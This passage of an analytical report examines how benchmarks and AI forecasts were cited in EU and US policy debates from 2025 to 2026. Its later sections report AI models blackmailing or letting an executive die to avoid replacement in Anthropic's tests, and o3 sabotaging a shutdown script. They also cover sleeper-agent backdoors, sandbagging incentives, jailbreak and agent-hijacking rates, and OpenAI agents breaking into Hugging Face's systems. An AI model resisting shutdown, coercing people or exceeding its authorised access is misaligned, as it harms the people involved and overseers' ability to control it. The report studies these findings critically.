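These are the estimates METR first published for each model. It enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. In its original paper, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. The table, which covers a single year of data, implies a doubling time of around three months.

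The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report stated that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That agrees with METR's late 2025 estimates for an 80% success rate. A witness citing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate could have said nearly five hours at that time, almost ten times as long. Either figure would have been correct only if the listener knew which success rate it referred to.

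The measure has other weaknesses, some of which METR identified itself:

- The tasks are tidy. They have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, unlike much professional work. In a follow-up study of 18 real programming tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use as it was.
- The human times depend on the humans. METR's hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some problems as people who already knew the code. Timing the insiders would have made the horizon much shorter.
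- There are few long tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and for Claude Opus 4.6 from 6 hours to 98. METR called the second estimate extremely noisy because the model could do nearly everything in the set.

The trend is better supported than any single value, since later models handle much longer work than earlier ones on the same set of tasks. The trend doesn't transfer directly to law, medicine or laboratory work, where nobody has measured horizons in the same way on a comparable scale. Companies have released several stronger models since February 2026, so the 14.5-hour figure is also out of date.

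### "Already next year"

In May 2025, between the two full editions of the safety report, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen predicted when AI would approach human reasoning, which the report's experts had avoided doing. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she argued for a more flexible EU budget and recalled that when the existing one was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

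She cited no test or source and did not say who had expected 2050. "Human reasoning" is a construct, and she did not specify whose reasoning she meant or how close AI would have to come to "approach" it.

Her argument depended little on the forecast itself. She complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget at the outset and keeps less than 4% flexible, although nobody can know what it will face in a few years' time. To make that point, she only needed to show that expectations about AI had changed a great deal. In her next sentence she said it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. If official expectations had just moved by 24 years, that was also a reason to distrust the new date.

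The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence under EU rules on access to documents. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the reply took about three months. The Commission attributed the statement to its services' professional knowledge and a review of scientific literature. It also named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Bengio.

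On November 10, 2025, the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists and scholars asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's opening, which calls the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and attributes it to Amodei, Huang and Altman. The signatories dismissed the three men's claims as marketing. The opening leaves out Bengio, the only one of the four who does not run an AI or chip company. Including him would have weakened the charge of marketing, but the statement would still have been a forecast. In 2023, he had estimated that human-level AI was a few years to a couple of decades away. Amodei had written in October 2024 that "powerful AI" might come as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

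The Commission did not retract the statement. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". This claim was much better than the original and enough to support the point about budgets, but it was a different claim, because von der Leyen had given a year. The spokesperson cited no test result for either claim.

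Her critics and the press also altered her words. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) said she had claimed that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. The forum post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* replaced human-level reasoning with human-level AI in general, though someone replied that "approaching" was a reasonable word and that she was probably just updating her view based on what experts said. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) changed the subject to AI that surpasses people, which she did not mention in the speech.

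The ICCL found that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission answered that its staff use AI under human oversight. An official seems to have used a chatbot to look for a source, which is a poor way to document a president's claim but does not make the source wrong.

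#### Poorly supported and largely right

Von der Leyen's forecast had weak support when she made it. The Commission's named sources included three executives with money at stake, and the Commission cited no measurement of reasoning. Better evidence was available. Three months earlier, OpenAI had published o3's gold-medal score on the informatics olympiad problems, and the International AI Safety Report, which the EU had helped to oversee, contained many such results. These would have supported a statement that AI was improving quickly at hard, well-defined problems, but not a particular year for "human reasoning".

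The letter went too far in the other direction. In 2025, a forecast about 2026 could be unsupported, but nobody could yet know that it was inaccurate. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories also held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. By then, general-purpose models had achieved gold-medal scores at that summer's mathematics and informatics olympiads. Those results were empirical data supporting such predictions, though they did not prove them.

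By late 2026, the forecast had held up well as worded. Models had far exceeded expert scores on GPQA, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The word "approach" now understated the progress in mathematics. The stronger claim that others attributed to her, human-level AI across the board, still cannot be scored because there is no agreed test for it.

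Even if the date proves right, the evidence for it is no stronger. Officials who trust company leaders' predictions cannot tell when those leaders will be wrong, and the Commission also regulates some of their companies.

The speech fitted the Commission's wider strategy. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Shrishak, an ICCL researcher who signed the letter, and Birhane, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, quote the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. According to the plan, the next generation of frontier models should "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, and object that he gave no evidence. Such statements matter because they accompany spending. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within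 five to seven years, although some reasons for building data centres do not depend on AGI. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 at least included support for the science of testing AI.

### What Article 51 does with benchmarks

The EU's AI Act is the only text of this period that gives benchmarks legal force, and it is often described as classifying models by benchmark score. A company whose general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

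Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to evaluate with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also classify a model this way by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The article doesn't name any benchmark or set a qualifying score.

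Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but would be far from it now, even though its answers have not changed.

The only number in Article 51 is an amount of computation. If developers use more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model, the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

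6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would stay below it, at about 6.6 × 10^24, at least before adding fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which Recital 111 also counts.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The company notifies the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives the reason for the second condition: developers plan and reserve computing power well in advance. They can therefore know that a model will cross the line before it exists, which no benchmark could tell them.
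2. The company may contest the presumption. As Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite the computation.
3. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after its scientific panel raises an alert. For this it uses the criteria in Annex XIII.

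Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria. The first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output, such as text. The fifth covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, along with the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The sixth is impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users, and the seventh is the number of registered end users. A widely used model could therefore come under scrutiny even if its test scores were unremarkable.

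Classification therefore normally begins with computation, contrary to the common summary. The summary is right that benchmark results can matter, both when the Commission considers a smaller model and when a company disputes the presumption. In a dispute, a company that advertises high scores to customers would want low ones for the regulator, which creates a motive for sandbagging (deliberately making a model score below its ability).

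Training computation is a rough substitute for a test. Recital 111 calls it "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and better training methods let developers get more capability from the same amount. But a company cannot change the result by choosing a different prompt, and people need only agree that it measures the amount of arithmetic. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of further legislation. In the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

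Under Recital 111, any benchmarks the Commission adds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. This is a requirement for what Salaudeen and colleagues call criterion validity. The gap between models' virology scores and the results of the laboratory trial with novices shows how hard that requirement is to meet.

The Commission's research centre has published one proposal, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It takes many models' scores on varied existing benchmarks and uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. These combinations give each model a position on a few scales, so regulators can see which models are close to the most advanced. No single benchmark decides the result, so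 a company would gain less by training for one test. However, the scales would measure general capability rather than danger, and regulators would have to replace the benchmarks whenever the best models all scored near the top.

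## Chinese models, AGI and staged safety tests in Congress, 2025

While EU officials were working out how benchmarks might help decide which models to regulate, members of the US Congress were citing test results in arguments about whether China was catching up. Congress had heard the idea of a race to AGI before most of those results came out. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI at the top of its annual recommendations.

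The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, because a system could match a typical adult at everything and still be worse at math than the best mathematicians. The commission proposed no test for either standard. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to want to build AGI first, but it doesn't show that any country is racing to do so. The journalist Garrison Lovely noted at the time that the commission offered little evidence that China's government was trying to build AGI.

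### What DeepSeek's scores showed

Two months later there was at least evidence that a Chinese company could compete. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that, like OpenAI's o1, reasons at length before answering. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. In its technical paper, DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1.

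| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The AIME has 30 problems, so R1's lead there amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, so nobody had run the two models under identical conditions. The first two rows are effectively ties, but the last shows a large gap.

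On April 8, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Stevens (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described R1 as "on par with some of the most advanced American AI systems". The word "some" makes this a fair summary, since OpenAI had announced but not yet released o3, which scored 96.7% on the AIME. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, discussed newer Chinese models and said one from Tencent had outperformed some American models "on many benchmarks". He did not name the American models or the benchmarks in that sentence.

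Others left out the word "some". CyberScoop reported from the hearing that China "appears to have caught up to the U.S." In *DeepSeek*, the think tank CSIS introduced the testimony of its own witness, Allen, as partly about "China's growing edge". That sounds as if China were ahead, though the phrase also referred to progress in chips. The witnesses seem to have been more careful. Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025) summarises their message as a warning not to dismiss China's gains as mere imitation.

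The Washington Times (2025) covered the hearing alongside that week's AI Index from Stanford, which found that America still produced more of the top models but China was gaining ground. The size of China's gain depended on the test. According to the index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, but only from 13.5 to 8.1 on MMMU, a set of questions with images.

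A week after the hearing, a House select committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security, on grounds that did not depend on test scores. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) reports that the committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and training its models on data taken unlawfully from US companies.

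### "Two months to six months"

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked four technology executives how close China was to the United States in AI. Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for regulation two years earlier, said it was "very hard to say how far ahead we are" but "not a huge amount of time".

Senator Eric Schmitt was more specific. In Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, he says that "the best estimates I suppose" put China "two months to six months behind maybe" on language models and a couple of years behind on chips. Senator Cynthia Lummis later said that America's lead was "shrinking to about only six months". Her figure matched the top of Schmitt's range and left out his hedges, though she may not have taken it from him. Neither senator named a test or a source, and no witness asked for one.

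Getting from a score to a number of months takes several steps. Someone has to choose a test, note the Chinese model's score and release date, and find the first American model that did at least as well. The time between the two releases is the lag. R1's own results give three quite different answers:

| Test | R1's score | Earlier American model with a higher score | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
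| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | o1 in "pro" mode, 86%, December 2024 | About six weeks |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | o1-preview, 73.3%, September 2024 | About four months |
| SimpleQA | 30.1% | GPT-4o, 38.2%, May 2024 | At least eight months |

Schmitt's range is therefore plausible, but so is a longer one. The estimate also depends on whether the count starts when a company announces a model or when it releases one. A six-month lag means that China's best model scores about what America's best scored six months ago. Listeners are likely to take "shrinking to about only six months" to mean that China will catch up in six months, which does not follow.

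Speakers at the hearings cited the narrow lead when discussing very different policies. Lummis mentioned it in a question about the burden of differing state AI laws, and Altman replied that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow companies down. He also told Cruz that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". At the April hearing, several experts had cited the same Chinese progress in recommending new export restrictions. The executives in May welcomed President Trump's plan to rescind an existing rule on chip exports but accepted that some controls were necessary.

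The witnesses also disagreed about how much DeepSeek mattered. Altman called it "not a huge deal", while Michael Intrator of the computing company CoreWeave called it a "starting gun" for public awareness. Brad Smith of Microsoft thought the race would go to the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, and benchmarks do not measure adoption.

Only once did a senator ask Altman for a measurement, and he didn't give one. Amy Klobuchar cited a New York Times report that hallucinations, the false statements that models generate, were getting worse, and asked what metrics OpenAI used. Altman answered that they were "getting much better". Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that it uses to provoke hallucinations. Its new models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated on 33% and 48% of the questions, compared with 16% for the older o1.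 Altman went on to compare current models with those at ChatGPT's launch, and he may well have been right about that period. But the committee didn't hear OpenAI's latest results on its own test, which showed hallucinations increasing.

### The government's own tests

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan contains no benchmark scores and no date for AGI. It acknowledges that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it calls for investment in the science of measuring AI. It assigns much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was to evaluate leading models for national security risks, look for security flaws in foreign ones, and study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

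CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The main conclusion, as given in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

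The security results were more striking. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that agents built on that model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. This second result is harder to interpret because it gives only a ratio, and 12 times a tiny risk may still be small.

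Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, drew a political conclusion from the results. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes his warning that relying on these models was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare without finding any malicious code. Both had a point, because the hijacking result matters a great deal to a company choosing a model for an agent that reads strangers' emails, but little to a researcher running R1 offline to solve equations. CAISI's propaganda test was also one-sided. It found that DeepSeek echoed inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as US models did, but it did not look for any other government's propaganda.

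None of this expressed the gap in months, and CAISI's later results suggest why that would be hard. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date. NIST published the scores, from which these are taken:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Maths | 100% | 97% | 3 |
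| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The table can be cited to show either that China has caught up (top row) or that it is far behind (bottom row). The comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is also mixed. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on both maths contests but scored 44% to its 60% on PortBench.

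Part of the explanation is that a test can't show much of a lead when every model scores above 90%. Another part is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI describes the questions of two tests as held out from the public, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, and the gap is large on both. The contrast is clearest on the two software tests, where the gap is 7 points on the public one and 34 on the one CAISI built. The 34-point gap is probably the better guide for policies that depend on how well models handle unfamiliar work, such as export controls. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the table reflects only one moment in 2026.

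### Superintelligence before the select committee

On June 25, 2025, the committee that had called DeepSeek a profound threat held a hearing on AI competition with China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, played a clip from "The Matrix" and described the film's machine army as a form of AGI. He also announced the AGI Safety Act, a bill to require AGI to be "aligned with human values". *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the members' awareness of AGI "unthinkable just months ago".

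Members now treated superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a matter for national strategy. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Ritchie Torres called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the century's superpower. The commission had made the same comparison for AGI seven months earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Torres that the analogy was partly wrong because private companies had created the technology. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, thought superintelligence might arrive within several years, but told members they urgently needed data on what more powerful systems could do. He asked for a classified programme to test for loss of control.

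Clark's forecast became more definite as the hearing went on. In his opening statement he said that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He told Darin LaHood that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". Later, answering Ro Khanna, he said that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027. He did not cite a test for any of the three statements.

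Krishnamoorthi presented his own small test, in which his staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy choice. Claude refused and DeepSeek wrote it. This was a better trial than the ones senators had described in 2023 because both models received the same request, but it was still a single prompt. Clark drew a much broader conclusion, that DeepSeek tests its models for conformity with party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that".

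### The blackmail test

The safety result that members discussed most came from Clark's company, Anthropic, which had described it in May in the report released with Claude Opus 4. Researchers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and asked it to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair.

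The researchers gave the model only two options, accepting its replacement or using the affair as blackmail. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

On June 20, five days before the hearing, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model played the role of an AI that learned an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 79%. In a control version, with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the AI's goals and the company's, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

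Anthropic ran the test to find out whether models would resort to blackmail at all before companies gave them more access to email and other systems. A contrived scenario is reasonable for that purpose, much as engineers deliberately crash cars into walls. But the blackmail rates apply only to the scenario. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use is the chance that a similar situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the model then resorts to blackmail. Anthropic measured only the second probability, under extreme conditions, and the first was unknown.

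Clark described most of this fairly in his opening statement. He said that the company was fictional, that the situation was extreme, and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. But he said only that Claude attempted blackmail "in some scenarios", leaving out the 84 per cent rate, which would have made the result sound worse. He also left out a detail that would have made it sound less alarming, which is that the model had only two choices.

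Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, then raised the same test, which he had read about in Clark's newsletter. He was unsure of the model at first ("I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude") and said that it had tried to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". That last detail, which isn't part of the blackmail scenario, resembles a test from the same spring by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In that test, OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script after being told to allow the shutdown.

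The rest of Dunn's account was accurate but incomplete. He stressed that this was an experiment and pointed out, as Clark had not, that the model used the damaging information without trying to verify it. Like Clark, he gave no rate and did not say that the researchers had ruled out milder options. He then asked whether he should worry that his own computer might "turn on me" and use his banking data.

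Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Publication is a reason to expect to hear about problems, but not to think that anyone has solved them. He could have answered better by saying that Dunn's computer was unlikely to be in anything like the test scenario, and that the model behaved very differently when it was not under threat.

Instead, Clark turned to China, saying that Americans would know about such behaviour in US models, "but you won't know about it if it occurs in Chinese models". His company's own study contradicted this. It had just reported R1's 79%, a result that could be measured because outsiders can run and test DeepSeek's models. Clark's claim was stronger for models that Chinese companies keep private, but he did not make that distinction. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

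Dunn had also asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that seem harmless until a specific word or phrase triggers other behaviour, and estimated that a team would need a month to check one model for this. Anthropic had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into its own models for that research. It showed that such behaviour is possible and hard to remove, but did not find it in a Chinese model.

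In another exchange, Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". He was referring to a more extreme scenario in the June study, in which the AI could cancel an emergency alert while the executive was trapped in a server room. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, and Anthropic called the set-up extremely contrived. Clark first answered that models "sometimes" take such actions in edge cases, then said yes when Krishnamoorthi pressed him.

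Later, Clark told Nathaniel Moran that nobody would want an AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor. "Very occasionally" was inaccurate, because blackmail happened in most runs of the test and, by Clark's own account, nobody had seen it in the real world.

### Two hours and 17 minutes

A House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI capability again on September 17. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, cited METR's measurements under oath (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, transcript, 2025). He said that GPT-5 could do tasks that take a human engineer an average of two hours and 17 minutes, and that this length had been doubling every four to seven months. Two more doublings, which would take 8 to 14 months, would bring AI agents that could do a full eight-hour day's work on their own.

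The arithmetic is right, since two doublings of 137 minutes come to just over nine hours. But Hammond left out that METR's figure assumes a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon was about 25 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take a little over four doublings, or 17 to 30 months at the same pace, putting the milestone between early 2027 and early 2028.

Progress on the measure Hammond used was faster than he predicted. Within five months of the hearing, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours at a 50% success rate. It reached only about one hour at an 80% success rate, so his forecast was much too early for a model that an employer could leave to work alone all day.

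He also thought it plausible that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would appear by the end of 2025. He pointed to recent scientific and mathematical discoveries by AI, but named no test for when a system had become superintelligent. Hammond cited Clark's June testimony for the arrival of "transformative AI", a forecast Clark had made without a test.

The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, mentioned that Elon Musk expected the "singularity", the point at which AI can build its own successors, as early as 2026. Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive" and said he leaned towards 2029. Minutes later, John McGuire wrongly attributed the earlier date to Hammond, telling him that "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". Nobody corrected McGuire, who then asked another witness for her date.

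Eric Burlison asked about AI that was already improving itself. He read a passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design ever better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Hammond cited AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, as an example, saying it had beaten a mathematical bound that had stood for 47 years. Burlison then entered Google's article about AlphaEvolve into the record.

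The result was real, but Hammond gave the wrong number. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids of numbers, called matrices, with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers, improving on a 56-year-old result. Hammond's 47 may come from an earlier Google system, AlphaTensor, which needed only 47 multiplications in a more restricted kind of arithmetic.

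Faster matrix multiplication matters to AI because models spend most of their computation on it, but this discovery did not improve Google's models. The article contained a more direct answer to Burlison's question, which nobody at the hearing mentioned. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, had sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%. This was a case of AI helping to build AI, although a 1% reduction is far short of what the machine in Good's passage would achieve.

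## Solved problems, hacking ability and incidents as evidence, 2026

When Hammond cited AlphaEvolve in 2025, using a solved problem as evidence was still unusual. In 2026 policymakers heard much more about things AI had done outside exams, such as proving theorems, writing most of a company's code and breaking into another company's computers. Daniel Kokotajlo's spoken testimony to the Senate, Terence Tao's written testimony to the House and the British government's account of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's statement to MPs contain no exam results or named benchmarks.

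Three statements can't establish a trend, but there was good reason to expect one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November that benchmarks were rapidly becoming less useful for distinguishing between models, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet one of the year's most important findings, that AI was speeding up AI research, depended on benchmark scores.

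### Mythos and the banks

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software.

Officials reacted quickly to Mythos. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it triggered an urgent meeting on April 7 between bank chief executives, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell. On April 16, members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI with executives and academics at a roundtable, where many worried openly about Mythos, according to the news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't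 think it's going to kill us", and asked for federal funding for safety research.

The reporter wrote that Mythos had an "apparent ability" to hack banks and government agencies, and attributed this claim to the company. Withholding a product costs money, which makes such a claim more believable, but it is also good publicity. A letter published by Senate Democrats asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan to deal with "frontier AI-enabled hacking" by July 1, and called the coming changes "unparalleled".

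Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was less clear whether Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding them. Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input, while exploiting it means writing code that uses the mistake to gain access or control.

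Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so at the earlier rate of progress a model this good at exploitation would have appeared around November 2026. Congress had less time to prepare than it might have expected, but it would have faced the same problem by the end of the year. The review supports part of what legislators had heard, but it does not show that Mythos could break into a bank, where staff may notice an intruder and shut down the affected systems.

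On June 4, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses including Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026) describes her team's work as tracking attackers. That work gave members a source of evidence other than model tests, though it came from a company that develops models.

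Five days after the hearing, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A legislator still citing the April restriction on Mythos in late June would therefore have been right that Anthropic limited access to the hacking ability, but wrong to assume that only a few organisations had a model this capable.

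### From a test to a break-in

Stronger evidence that AI could hack a real company came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation. According to the Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible.

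Hacking benchmarks test models on targets that the testers have prepared. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, and its staff were trying to keep intruders out. The break-in therefore showed that AI agents can get into a working company's systems without a person directing each step, which the Mythos results had not settled.

The break-in does not show how often agents try such things or how often they would succeed. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many agents OpenAI and others had run under similar conditions without an incident. By the same account, the break-in caused no consequential harm, so it matters mainly for what it suggests about later, more capable agents.

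Legislators treated the Hugging Face breach as a serious warning. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he also used recent warnings about AI's existential risk to support the inquiry. The breach is good evidence about OpenAI's controls but much weaker evidence about human extinction. A UK parliamentary committee asked the government the narrower question of whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the incident.

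On September 30, as concern rose in Congress, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". Altman declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI had acknowledged that the breach was serious but dismissed a lawsuit over it as "completely without merit". METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

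### What Kokotajlo observed and what he forecast

Kokotajlo, who testified beside Painter, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In his five-minute statement (Kokotajlo 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he moved within a few sentences from current events to a forecast, and the two need separate checking.

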